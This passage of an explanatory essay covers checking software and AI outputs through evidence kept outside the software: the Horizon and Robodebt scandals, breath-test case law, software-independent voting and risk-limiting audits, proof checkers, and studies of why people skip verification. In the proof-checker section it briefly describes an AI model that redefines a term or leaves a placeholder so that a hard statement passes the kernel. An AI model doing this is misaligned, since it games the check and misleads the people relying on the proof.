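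Before Levitt spoke, Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, cited examples of stricter rules abroad from a letter she had sent him. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authenticating evidence. In the debate, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, he said that these countries' criminal courts had not stopped functioning. This weakens the prediction of collapse, though Levitt acknowledged that the comparisons needed more work, and a rule that looks strict as written may in practice require only a routine form. CILEX, the legal executives' professional body, similarly argued in *Use of evidence generated by software* (2025) that practitioners would soon settle on what proof was enough and that the burden would then ease.

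Levitt said that once a defendant raised a real issue, the prosecution would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the computer was accurate. Baroness Kidron had asked, in a speech also published by Parallel Parliament, how a person could raise such an issue without proper access to the system. Misra knew that her figures were wrong, but she could not point to a fault. Levitt partly addressed this difficulty by promising that the committee that writes the criminal courts' procedural rules would be asked to draft safeguards, including fuller disclosure where computer evidence could decide an issue. Chakrabarti then withdrew her amendment.

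The presumption was still in place in late 2026. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026), most of which took effect on October 5, did not change the rules on disclosure, expert evidence or hearsay. In September, the government's page for *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) still listed it as a "Closed call for evidence".

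### Robodebt's averaged incomes

Horizon's victims could not access the evidence because it was inside the system. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, good evidence existed outside the system, but the government required the people it accused to find it.

Australia's Department of Human Services began the Robodebt scheme in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits dating back to the financial year 2010–11. It compared the income people had reported with annual figures from the tax office. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, which an annual figure does not show. When the department had no better information, its system divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that this "income averaging" neither produced accurate results nor complied with the law.

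Suppose someone works for the first half of the year and earns A$26,000, or A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. The job then ends, and for the other 13 fortnights the person claims a benefit and truthfully reports no income. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. If the tax record does not show when the job ended, averaging gives these results:

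| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | A$550 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | None claimed | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | A$125 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$425 |

The system calculates that the person owes 13 × A$425, or A$5,525, although every payment was correct. The tax office's figure is also correct and consistent with everything the person reported. The supposed discrepancy comes entirely from assuming that earnings were spread evenly. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that this assumption suits few people without standard full-time hours. It works especially badly for students, because the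 tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

According to the commission's report, quoted by LSJ, the department used averaging fairly rarely before Robodebt, usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other information suggesting the result would be reliable. Robodebt kept the calculation but removed much of that protection.

A person could disprove the debt by showing what they had earned in each fortnight. This often meant finding bank statements and payslips from several years earlier, perhaps from an employer that had since closed. The department had the power to demand these documents from employers and banks. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that the scheme in effect moved the burden of proof from a powerful agency to individual recipients, who also had few ways to ask why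 the debt existed.

According to the commission's text, reproduced by Barnold Law (2023), the department could take the money from current benefits, send debt collectors after people who did not respond, and seize their tax refunds. A missing payslip therefore worked in the department's favour. Keeping payslips did not always help. One shift worker told a parliamentary committee that they had been told to guess each fortnight's earnings and later received a huge debt. "I gave them some payslips but that didn't change a thing," the worker said, in testimony reproduced by Barnold Law (2022).

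Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the department kept raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). That month, the government conceded in court that one such debt was unlawful. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the total claimed at about A$1.76 billion, from about 433,000 people. Whiteford had warned about averaging in 2017. Anyone who knew how the scheme worked could have spotted the flaw with an example like the one above, but a recipient who saw only the final debt had much less chance of doing so.

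### Breath samples and machine evidence in American courts

Horizon's records and Robodebt's payslips could be kept at little cost. But sometimes the best evidence is a physical sample, which the testing machine may use up. In *California v. Trombetta* (1984), the US Supreme Court considered whether the police must keep such a sample.

Police stopped several drivers and tested their breath with an Intoxilyzer, which estimates blood alcohol by passing infrared light through a breath sample and then discards the sample. The drivers argued that the police could have saved a sample with equipment already available, and that without one they could not check the reading. A California appeals court agreed.

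The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It held that the Constitution requires the police to keep evidence only if its value to the defence is apparent before they destroy it and the defendant cannot reasonably get comparable evidence elsewhere. The drivers' breath samples met neither condition. The state had tested the Intoxilyzer and approved it as accurate, so a saved sample would very probably have confirmed the reading. The drivers could also challenge the result by inspecting the machine and its calibration records, looking for interference from radio waves or chemicals, and questioning the officer about mistakes in using it. They could also have chosen a blood or urine test, for which the state normally kept samples. The police had followed their normal practice in good faith.

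These are reasonable arguments, and the drivers had far more to work with than the subpostmasters did. But the court relied partly on the machine's general accuracy to decide that nobody needed to check a particular reading. A machine that is right 99 times in 100 is still wrong once, and calibration records may not show which time that was. The sample's value to the defence also could not have been apparent without a second test. In 1982, an Alaska appeals court had taken the other view, requiring the police to keep a breath sample or give the driver some other way to verify the result.

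In 1988, the Supreme Court went further in *Arizona v. Youngblood*, holding that losing evidence that might have helped a defendant violates the Constitution only if the police acted in bad faith. The police had not properly refrigerated clothing from a sexual assault. In 2000, a DNA test of the remaining evidence showed that Larry Youngblood was innocent. His case shows that losing evidence can harm an innocent defendant even when the police act in good faith, though it did not involve a machine's reading.

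Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 addresses the reliability of the machine itself. US courts already require expert witnesses to base their opinions on sufficient data and to apply reliable methods reliably, but a lawyer might avoid that test by presenting an AI system's output without an expert. The draft rule would hold such output to the same standard as an expert's testimony. It would exempt simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers.

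The judiciary's rules committee published the draft in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. It was not in force in December 2026 and, under the usual timetable, could not take effect before December 2027. The Justice Department opposed it, and some critics fear that it would encourage lawyers to offer machine outputs with no expert to cross-examine. The rule would require the party offering an output to show that it was reliable, which the English presumption does not. But the draft gives the other side no new right to see the data or the software. *Principles to govern regulation of digital and machine evidence* argues for such access as well, proposing rights to see the government's evidence and technology that might clear a defendant, along with a right to contest machine outputs.

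### How much access a challenge needs

There are good reasons not to open every system to everyone who disputes its output. Retrieving old records costs money, and some people will request them only to delay a case. Fraud prosecutions can involve thousands of digital documents, as the UK government pointed out when it sought views on reform. Records can also contain other people's private information. A branch's Horizon log would include its customers' pensions and bill payments. Companies want to protect their source code from competitors, and publishing it could help attackers.

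These objections apply much more strongly to some records than to others. A subpostmaster disputing a shortfall needed the branch's own transactions, a note of any changes Fujitsu had made to them, and a list of known errors. None of this would have required Fujitsu to publish its source code. The subpostmaster had already handled most of the private information, since the customers were the branch's own. The records would also have been needed only in disputes, while the burden Levitt feared would arise in nearly every criminal case.

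When a challenge depends on the code, a court can let experts examine it in confidence. New Jersey did this with the Alcotest, another breath-testing machine, and the experts found a programming fault that could affect the result when a driver gave a third breath sample. In *State v. Chun* (2008), the state's Supreme Court found the machine generally reliable but required a correction for those cases. The inspection therefore supported most prosecutions and protected the drivers whom the fault might have harmed.

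Access to records does not help much without the skill to use them. The Horizon claimants needed a computer expert to work through thousands of technical records, and the litigation was so expensive that most of their £57.75 million settlement went on legal and funding costs. Most people disputing a debt of a few thousand pounds could not do the same. Giving them a readable record at the time of the transaction would be cheaper, and some systems leave paper records that allow an outside check.

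A right of access is also worthless if nobody has kept the records. Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture, which ran from floppy disks, and the Post Office prosecuted people based on its figures too. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords in March 2026 that when he first raised these cases, the Post Office had no information about the system. Campaigners and former users had to piece together how it worked. By then, the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal, brought on behalf of a woman who had died.

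## Designs that leave evidence outside the software

The Post Office could have given subpostmasters their own copy of every Horizon transaction. An election office cannot do the same for voters, because a receipt showing how someone voted would make it easy to buy votes. Officials therefore have to convince the losing side that the count was right without being able to show who voted for whom. Researchers have worked out in unusual detail how to do this without asking anyone to trust the software.

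### Software independence

In *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, Rivest and Wack (2006) call a voting system software-independent if "an undetected change or error in its software" cannot lead to "an undetectable change or error in an election outcome". The software may still have faults, but a fault that changes who wins must leave some sign outside the software. A system is strongly software-independent if officials can also correct the outcome without holding the election again. Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and John Wack, who worked at the US standards agency NIST, wrote the definition for the people drafting national guidelines on voting machines.

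Suppose a voter touches Alvarez's name on a paperless machine, and a fault makes it store a vote for Brown. The screen can still show Alvarez, so the voter sees nothing wrong, and a recount only adds up the same stored votes. The machine fails the test because the only record of the vote comes from the software that made the mistake.

Now suppose the voter fills in an oval next to Alvarez's name on paper and feeds the ballot into a scanner, which counts it and drops it into a locked box. The scanner's software could make the same mistake, but the voter marked the paper before any software read it, and officials can count the paper by hand. The system is strongly software-independent if the law lets them use that count as the official result, but it meets only the basic definition if they may use the paper just to reveal errors.

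Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, gives the maxim "Verify the election results, not the voting system". He suggests applying the definition of software independence by imagining that you can secretly replace the system's software with your own. If you could then change the winner without fear of detection, the system depends on its software.

Rivest and Wack thought that thorough software testing, the obvious alternative, was too expensive and too unreliable. They describe a machine that officials expected to hold 10,000 votes but held only 3,000. It lost 4,400 votes, and officials had to rerun part of the election. Testing on election day would probably have missed the fault, since few testers would enter more than 3,000 votes. Rivest and Wack also rejected a second electronic record made by another company's machine, because voters would then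 have to trust two pieces of software.

### Gaps in the definition

In *A Declaration of Software Independence*, Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023) found several gaps in the definition when they tried to write it as mathematics. Read literally, it allows a system that rejects every result, because such a system never misses an error. They therefore measure an audit by the largest chance that it rejects a correct outcome (*ε*) and the largest chance that it accepts a wrong one (*δ*). An official who ignored the ballots and rejected results by tossing a coin, even a biased one, would always have *ε* + *δ* = 1. A useful audit has to keep the sum below 1, and a full hand count of trustworthy ballots brings both numbers to zero.

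The original wording also requires only that detection be possible, however unlikely. If the software has altered 2 percent of the scans, auditors who compare one randomly chosen paper ballot with its scan have a 2 percent chance of noticing. The system still meets the definition, although Rivest said in his discussion that the chance of detection should be high enough.

Software independence also does not require that the public be able to detect errors. Jamroga and colleagues imagine an election in which one trusted official privately counts the paper ballots, compares the total with the scanner's, and raises the alarm if they differ. An honest official would catch a wrong total, so the system is software-independent. But the public could not tell whether the official was honest, much as subpostmasters could not tell whether Fujitsu had really investigated their complaints.

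People also have to decide what counts as the system. Rivest gives the example of an electronic poll book, the list staff use to check in voters. If it leaves no paper record, nobody can independently establish how many people voted, and extra ballots could go unnoticed even though the scanner passes the test.

A system can be verifiable even if no one has verified its results. Paper ballots in a warehouse make an election checkable, but someone has to examine them to find out whether the reported result is right. The federal guidelines adopted the principle in 2021, but Jamroga and colleagues point out that using such a system does not by itself give the public a reason to trust an outcome.

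### Checking an election with a few hundred ballots

Counting every ballot by hand is slow, and a small random sample is usually enough to check the result. A risk-limiting audit caps the chance of letting the result stand if the reported winner did not really win. This cap, called the risk limit, is often 5 percent. About fifteen US states required or authorized these audits by 2022, according to *ALPHA* (Stark, 2022).

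The best-known method comes from *BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012). Suppose the scanners report that Alvarez beat Brown by 55 percent to 45. Auditors draw ballots at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Starting from 1, they multiply a running number by 1.1 for each Alvarez ballot and by 0.9 for each Brown ballot. If the first four ballots are for Alvarez, Alvarez, Brown and Alvarez, the number goes to 1.1, 1.21, 1.089 and about 1.198. When it reaches 20, they stop and accept the result.

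The multipliers compare the reported result with a tie. A ballot has a 55 percent chance of being for Alvarez if the report is right and a 50 percent chance in a tie, so the multiplier for an Alvarez ballot is 0.55 / 0.50 = 1.1. The multiplier for a Brown ballot is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9. The running number is therefore the probability of drawing the ballots seen so far if the report is right, divided by the probability of drawing them in a tie. The stopping point is 1 divided by the risk limit, or 1 / 0.05 = 20.

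Thirty-two ballots in a row for Alvarez would be enough to stop, but in a 55–45 race auditors will also draw many for Brown. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which makes the expected sample easy to calculate. Each ballot adds, on average,

0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9 ≈ 0.005008

to the logarithm of the running number, which has to climb from 0 to ln 20, or about 2.9957. The last ballot usually carries it a little past the target. The formula in Blom, Stuckey and Teague (2019), in *RAIRE*, allows for this by adding half of ln 1.1, or about 0.0477:

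expected ballots ≈ (2.9957 + 0.0477) / 0.005008 ≈ 608

The formula does not include the size of the electorate, so about 608 ballots are enough on average for a city or for a state with ten million voters. The number of ballots needed depends far more on the margin.

| Reported result | Expected sample at a 5 percent risk limit |
|---|---|
| 60–40 | 153 |
| 55–45 | 608 |
| 52–48 | About 3,800 |
| 51–49 | About 15,000 |
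| 50.5–49.5 | About 60,000 |

Halving the margin of victory roughly quadruples the number of ballots an audit must sample. Lindeman and colleagues calculated that the median expected sample for 255 state presidential contests between 1992 and 2008 was only 307 ballots. But Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues (2020) found in *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* that for New Hampshire's very close 2016 presidential race, a first batch with a 90 percent chance of finishing the audit would exceed the number of ballots cast, so officials might as well count them all.

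The number of ballots an audit needs also depends on luck. For a 55–45 result and a looser risk limit of 10 percent, Zagórski and colleagues calculated that an audit would need about 466 ballots on average. Half of all audits would finish within 332, but one in a hundred would need more than 2,155. In practice, auditors draw ballots in batches, which makes BRAVO less efficient if they apply its rule only at the end of each batch. Zagórski and colleagues designed a rule for this case that needs about half as many ballots in the first batch.

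If the report is wrong and the race was a tie, a ballot is equally likely to be for Alvarez or Brown, so the average multiplier is 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1. The running number then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1, plays a fair game and cannot go into debt. The gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, because a greater chance would raise the average amount held above $1, which is impossible in a fair game. Stark uses a general form of this argument, known as Ville's inequality, to prove that the risk limit holds however long the auditors continue.

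If Brown really won by 55 to 45, the running number tends to shrink, and applying the gambler's argument to its cube shows that its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 8,000. When the number doesn't reach 20, the auditors don't declare the result wrong, but officials eventually count all the ballots by hand and use that count instead.

The method works less well when the reported winner is right but the reported shares are wrong. If Alvarez really won, but by 52 to 48, the running number tends to drift slowly down, and officials may have to count every ballot to confirm a correct result. Stark's ALPHA method avoids much of this extra counting by updating the expected share from the ballots already drawn. In some of his examples, it needs about 100,000 times fewer ballots.

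### Printed ballots that voters do not check

A risk-limiting audit checks the reported winner against the paper ballots, so it cannot catch an error on the ballots themselves. With hand-marked ballots, voters mark the paper themselves. But many US voters use a ballot-marking device, a touchscreen computer that prints the ballot for them. If it prints Brown when the voter chose Alvarez, the ballot will count as a vote for Brown in the scan, the audit and a full hand count. Only the voter can catch the error, in the few moments before the ballot goes into the scanner.

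For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues set up a mock polling place in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in 2019 to see how often voters would check their printed ballots. They bought used voting machines on eBay and altered them to print one wrong choice on every ballot. The 241 participants voted in 13 contests from a recent local ballot, believing the study was about how easy the machines were to use. An observer noted whether each person looked at the printout for at least two seconds.

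| Help given | Participants | Looked at the printout | Told a poll worker about the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 39.7% | 6.6% |
| Sign above the scanner | 30 | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Spoken reminder before voting | 30 | 46.7% | 6.7% |
| Told after printing that the paper is the official record | 25 | 92.0% | 16.0% |
| Asked after printing whether they had reviewed every choice | 31 | 38.7% | 12.9% |
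| List of candidates to vote for, and told that the paper is official | 13 | 100% | 38.5% |
| List of candidates to vote for, and asked about every choice | 21 | 95.2% | 85.7% |

Reminders after printing raised reporting of errors to about 14 percent, while a sign and a reminder before voting had no clear effect. In one group, 92 percent of people looked at the printout, but only 16 percent reported the error. Results were best when people also had a list to compare with the printout. Without a list, people had to remember their choices in 13 contests. Some who noticed an error thought they might have made it themselves.

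These last results need caution because the groups were small and the lists were random. Participants may have checked carefully because they were told to vote for people they didn't know. A list of their own choices that voters wrote at home might work less well. The participants were also better educated than most American voters, and nothing was at stake, though several asked whether a real election was taking place.

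Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, are more optimistic about voters' ability to find errors. Only 25 of their 108 participants examined the printout, but 19 of those 25 found an error. Instructions raised the share who looked from 2 to 44 percent. Everyone in this experiment voted from a list, and on some ballots the researchers had altered 40 percent of the contests, so errors were easier to find than in most of the Michigan groups. Kortum (2022), in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, required participants to check against the list they had used, and the participants made only four mistakes in 1,440 contests. People can therefore check accurately when they have a list and must use it, but real voters have often had neither a list nor a requirement to check. Princeton CITP's *Why voters should mark ballots by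 hand* describes a study of a real polling place where half the voters did not inspect their printouts and the rest spent an average of 3.9 seconds on 18 contests.

A few complaints could prompt an investigation, so not every voter has to catch an error. Bernhard and colleagues calculated how many complaints to expect if someone altered just enough ballots to overturn a one-point margin. A polling place with 1,000 voters would get about 20 complaints if voters corrected 80 percent of the altered ballots, but only 1.25 if they corrected 20 percent. At the 6.6 percent rate from their experiment, the same calculation gives about one complaint for every three polling places, and officials could easily mistake those few complaints for ordinary confusion.

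A complaint is also weak evidence for anyone except the voter, since nobody else saw which name the voter touched. Even if officials believe it, they cannot determine from the paper how the other voters meant to vote, and they may have to hold the election again. A ballot-marking device may therefore meet the basic definition if enough voters check, but it does not meet the strong definition.

Wallach (2019), in *On the security of ballot marking devices*, argues that well-designed auditing procedures can give officials enough confidence in the devices. Stark and Xie (2019), in *They may look and look, yet not see*, reply that neither entering test votes nor counting spoiled ballots can reliably catch a fault that changes the winner, partly because voters can use the machines in too many different ways to test. The disagreement matters less if few people use the devices, because a cheat would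 then have to alter a much larger share of their ballots. Suppose the margin is half a point and officials act only if 1 percent of the devices' users complain. If everyone uses the devices, voters must catch more than 80 percent of the errors. In Maryland, where 1.8 percent of voters used them, Bernhard and colleagues put the figure at 6.7 percent.

Banning the devices would hurt voters who cannot mark paper by hand. A blind voter may also need software to read the printout aloud, so for that voter the check is not software-independent, as Rivest and Wack acknowledged. Reserving the devices mainly for voters who need them keeps them available to those voters and limits the damage a fault can do.

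### Radio beacons for aircraft that lose GPS

Aviation is an example of what it takes to keep independent evidence available after most people have stopped using it. Pilots once navigated across the United States mainly with VOR beacons, ground stations whose signals give the direction from the station to the aircraft. A pilot can work out a position from two beacons. GPS made most of these beacons unnecessary, and in 2011 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed shrinking the network gradually (FAA, 2016). Its final policy listed 308 beacons for removal, according to *NextGen won't eliminate VOR navigation altogether* from AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots.

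The FAA kept the remaining radio beacons as a backup called the Minimum Operational Network. The FAA's *Very High Frequency Omnidirectional Range Minimum Operational Network (VOR MON)* explains that an aircraft that loses GPS can fly from beacon to beacon until it leaves the affected area, or go to an airport where it can land without GPS. Such an airport should be within 100 nautical miles, and the FAA's *Backup Navigation During a GPS disruption* (2025) shows beacon coverage starting at 5,000 feet above the ground. Many airliners also have equipment that measures distances to ground stations, and the FAA (2026) describes the beacons as the backup for aircraft without it. The agency planned to close the reduction programme in July 2026 but was still maintaining the remaining beacons.

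When the Coast Guard shut down Loran-C, ships lost a second source of position. The FAA kept a backup for aircraft, but it also saved money by preserving only enough beacons to get them safely to the ground. A backup need not be as good as the system it backs up. Pilots flying from beacon to beacon may take a longer route, and those below 5,000 feet may receive no signal.

A pilot who knows that GPS has failed can navigate by the beacons instead, which is something like the recovery that the strong definition requires. If GPS shows a plausible but wrong position, as it did on the Royal Majesty, a beacon helps detect the error only if the pilot or another instrument compares the two. Pilots also need to know where the backup works and how to use it. Niles (2026) proposed making gaps in beacon coverage visible to pilots and controllers, and Flying magazine has advised its readers to keep their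 VOR skills sharp.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

AI models now write proofs of new mathematical results. A long proof in ordinary mathematical prose can take an expert weeks to check, and one wrong step can invalidate it.

A proof assistant can automate this check. In Lean, a widely used one, the author writes the statement and the proof in a formal language with fixed rules of reasoning. A small program called the kernel then checks that the rules allow each step of the proof. The result does not depend on how the AI model found the proof or how reliable the model usually is. A model that produces a thousand bad proofs and one good one is still useful, because the kernel rejects the bad ones.

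The kernel is also software, so the proof is independent of the AI model but not of all software. Jamroga and colleagues face the same problem with election auditors' programs. They argue that trusting such a program is reasonable if its inputs and purpose are public, because anyone who doubts it can write another version. This argument works well for proof checkers but not for large AI models, which nobody could rewrite from scratch to check one answer. A proof checker's rules are public, its kernel is short enough for specialists to read, and programmers have written separate checkers that can examine the same proof.

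Someone writing a Lean proof can still leave a gap with a placeholder or add an unproved assumption. Lean can list the assumptions behind a theorem, so a user can check for unusual ones. An AI model could also redefine a familiar term so that a hard statement becomes easy to prove. It is safer if someone else sets the statement and its definitions before the model begins.

Even then, the kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement matches what the user meant. Suppose a user wants to know whether two cubes of whole numbers can add up to another cube. Mathematicians have known for centuries that this is impossible for positive numbers. But if the formal statement doesn't exclude zero, an AI model can prove that the answer is yes, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The kernel will accept this proof because it is valid. A person has to notice the error in the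 statement, and in research mathematics a single statement may depend on hundreds of definitions.

A correct statement about a program may also fail to describe what happens outside it. An AI model might prove that a program for an infusion pump never gives more than the maximum dose for a patient's weight. The proof doesn't show whether a nurse typed the weight correctly or whether the pump delivers the amount the program specifies. Someone has to check the weight with a scale and the delivered amount with a measuring cylinder.

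When a checker rejects a proof, the user still doesn't know whether the theorem is true, because a true theorem can have a faulty proof. Paper ballots, by contrast, let officials replace a wrong result with a correct one.

### Which AI outputs allow such a design

This kind of design suits an AI output when something outside the model, such as a record, a rule or a later event, can show whether the output is right, and when checking the output is easier than producing it.

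| AI output | Evidence outside the model | What the check cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Work schedule | The staff's hours and the rules on rest breaks | Whether the staff can manage the work |
| Formal proof | A separate proof checker | Whether the statement says what the user meant |
| Totals copied from invoices | The original invoices | Whether the invoices are right |
| Notes on a medical appointment | A recording, if the clinic keeps one | Anything the patient did not say |
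| Sales forecast | The actual sales, months later | Whether to rely on the forecast today |
| Advice on whether to change careers | Facts about pay and vacancies | Whether the change would be a good one |

Whether an output can be checked sometimes depends on what people keep. If a clinic deletes the recording of an appointment once an AI model has written the notes, there is no separate record to check them against, as with votes in a paperless voting machine. A doctor may remember the appointment well enough to correct the notes that evening, but probably not a year later when a patient disputes them. Keeping recordings has drawbacks, including the risk to patients' privacy, so a clinic might keep them only until the patient has read and approved the notes.

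An organization that uses a model for thousands of similar decisions can check it by random sampling, as election audits do. Suppose an insurer uses AI to sort 100,000 claims. Staff draw 300 at random and decide each one from the original file, without seeing the model's answer. If the model were wrong on at least 1 percent of claims, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Finding no errors is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 1 percent, if the staff's own decisions are right.

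But this gives less protection than an election audit does. A few misread ballots usually don't change who wins, but each claimant needs the right decision on their own claim, and an error rate just under 1 percent could still leave nearly 1,000 people with the wrong one. The insurer can use the sample to decide whether to keep using the model. To protect individual claimants, the insurer also has to let them see the file and ask for a person to decide again.

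The design works poorly for advice and judgments of quality. A user can check the facts in career advice but has no record or rule to check the recommendation as a whole against. It works only partly for summaries, because a reader with the original document can check each sentence fairly quickly but has to read the whole document to find out whether the summary left out something important.

Some decisions also prevent anyone from checking whether they were right. If a bank rejects a loan applicant because an AI model predicts default, nobody finds out whether that person would have repaid. The bank could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject and track whether they repay. It would lose money on some of them, but otherwise it could only find the model's mistakes among the people it approved.

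## Why people who can check often do not

Evidence outside the software helps only if somebody looks at it. Most voters in the Michigan experiment who got no reminder didn't look at their printed ballots, and few people open the sources in Google's AI Overviews, though most of them could presumably read a ballot or a web page.

Researchers offer two main explanations. People may weigh the effort of checking against the harm an error would do, and skip the checks that don't seem worth it. Alternatively, working with automation may weaken their attention, so that they miss errors they want to catch. Easier checks and higher rewards should help people who are saving effort, but may do little for people whose attention has weakened.

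### What a check costs and what it saves

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people choose, not always consciously, whichever strategy seems to offer the most for the effort. They put the idea in words, but it is easy to write as an inequality. If *p* is the chance that an output is wrong, *d* the detection rate, *L* the loss from an error that gets through and *c* the cost of a check, then checking pays when

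*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a bookkeeper uses an AI model to copy amounts from invoices. Comparing an amount with the original invoice takes two minutes, or $1 in wages, and catches 90 percent of errors. An uncaught error costs $60 on average to fix. If *p* is the error rate, checking is worthwhile when *p* × 0.9 × $60 is more than $1, or when *p* is above about 1.9 percent. The table assumes that the bookkeeper checks every invoice when checking is worthwhile and none when it isn't.

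| Error rate | Average saving per check | Worth checking? | Errors left in 1,000 invoices | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.70 | Yes | 5 | $1,300 |
| 2% | $1.08 | Yes | 2 | $1,120 |
| 1% | $0.54 | No | 10 | $600 |
| 0.1% | $0.05 | No | 1 | $60 |

When the error rate falls from 2 to 1 percent, the bookkeeper stops checking, and the number of uncaught errors rises from 2 to 10. The total cost still falls by almost half, so stopping isn't careless. But one of those ten errors might be a misplaced decimal point that pays a supplier ten times too much.

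The bookkeeper may also miscalculate without noticing. People learn a system's error rate largely by checking it, so someone who has stopped checking may not find out that a software update has raised the rate to 5 percent. The person who decides whether to check also may not be the one harmed by the error. The Post Office avoided the work of consulting Horizon's audit store, while subpostmasters paid for the false shortfalls.

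Vasconcelos and colleagues tested 731 people with a simulated AI that suggested which of four exits led out of a maze. It was right about 80 percent of the time, close to what people managed alone. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. In the largest mazes, which were the hardest to solve alone, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. In smaller mazes, the route made no clear difference. Written directions ("left, up, right") took more work to follow and did not help. In another experiment, people over-relied on the AI less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them 1 cent.

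These results are good evidence that people respond to effort and reward. However, the researchers did not compare more and less accurate AIs or tell participants how accurate this one was, so the experiments do not show whether people, like the bookkeeper, stop checking as a system improves.

### Errors that people look at and miss

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed earlier studies and found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not fix this. Automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. The review concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

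Both explanations predict that people will miss more errors when they are busy, because a second task takes up attention and makes time more valuable. Their predictions differ more clearly for other changes.

| Change | If people are weighing costs | If attention is the problem |
|---|---|---|
| A larger reward for being right | They catch more errors | Little changes while they are busy |
| More expertise | They catch more, because checking is easier | Experts still miss errors |
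| A reminder that the system makes mistakes | They check more if they had underestimated the error rate | Little changes |
| Evidence already in front of them | They catch nearly all errors | They still miss some |

The maze experiments' results on rewards support the explanation that people skip checks to save effort, but the participants had only one task. Saving effort explains less well why the officers of the Royal Majesty missed the warning on a display they read every hour, or why many Michigan voters looked at their printed ballots and reported nothing. It may still be part of the explanation, since a quick glance takes less effort than a careful check.

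The review's conclusion about instructions seems too strong, since the Michigan voters reported more errors when poll workers reminded them at the right moment. The setting probably determines which explanation matters more. A nurse watching several patients has little attention to spare, while someone reading a chatbot's answer at home usually has time to check but may not want to.

### An experiment with the web one click away

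In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) made checking easy and recorded who did it. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. Each question appeared with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong for three questions chosen at random. A button below the answer opened a Google search, and participants could also use any other website or chatbot. With their consent, a browser extension recorded the web addresses they visited.

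Most participants visited ordinary websites, meaning sites other than chatbots and AI summaries, either for all six questions (82 people) or for none (63). The other 54 did so for some questions. Some of the 63 asked the chatbot a further question or consulted another AI, so only 13 percent used nothing beyond the answer they were shown.

Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked. Trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor, and people who trusted them more visited fewer outside sources. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as an attitude participants already had, but they measured it after the task. Someone who had just caught the chatbot in several mistakes might well have reported less trust, so part of the association could come from checking lowering trust.

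Access to the web did not protect people from wrong answers. For a question of typical difficulty, the researchers' statistical model implies that participants chose the right option about 70 percent of the time when the chatbot was right and about a quarter of the time when it was wrong, roughly what they would get by guessing among the four options. Participants did have some ability to tell good answers from bad, since the odds that they agreed with the chatbot were about three times as high when it was right.

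The experiment also compared a neutral chatbot with a warm one, which used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" The warm style did not change how often people checked, but it roughly doubled the odds that they agreed with a wrong answer (*p* = 0.030). For a typical participant, that is an increase from about a third of the time to about half. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases over-reliance. But the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). The simplest reading is that warmth makes people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it is right or wrong. Warmth had no clear effect on overall accuracy.

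These participants may also have been unusually willing to check. Most people who opened the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed had a search button on every page.

People who always check and people who never do seem to be following a habit more than weighing each question afresh. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos suggest in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely analyze each recommendation and instead form general rules about when to follow an AI. Such habits could still be a way to save effort, because deciding whether to check takes effort too. The experiment also gave people little reason to vary how often they checked, because every question was worth the same £0.10.

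Other evidence suggests that checking is partly a personal trait. In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) developed a 13-item questionnaire in six studies with 1,341 people. It measures, among other things, how inclined people are to verify an AI's output. People with higher scores checked more often and in more ways when they used a chatbot to judge whether claims were true, and judged more claims correctly.

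### Whether consulting another AI helped

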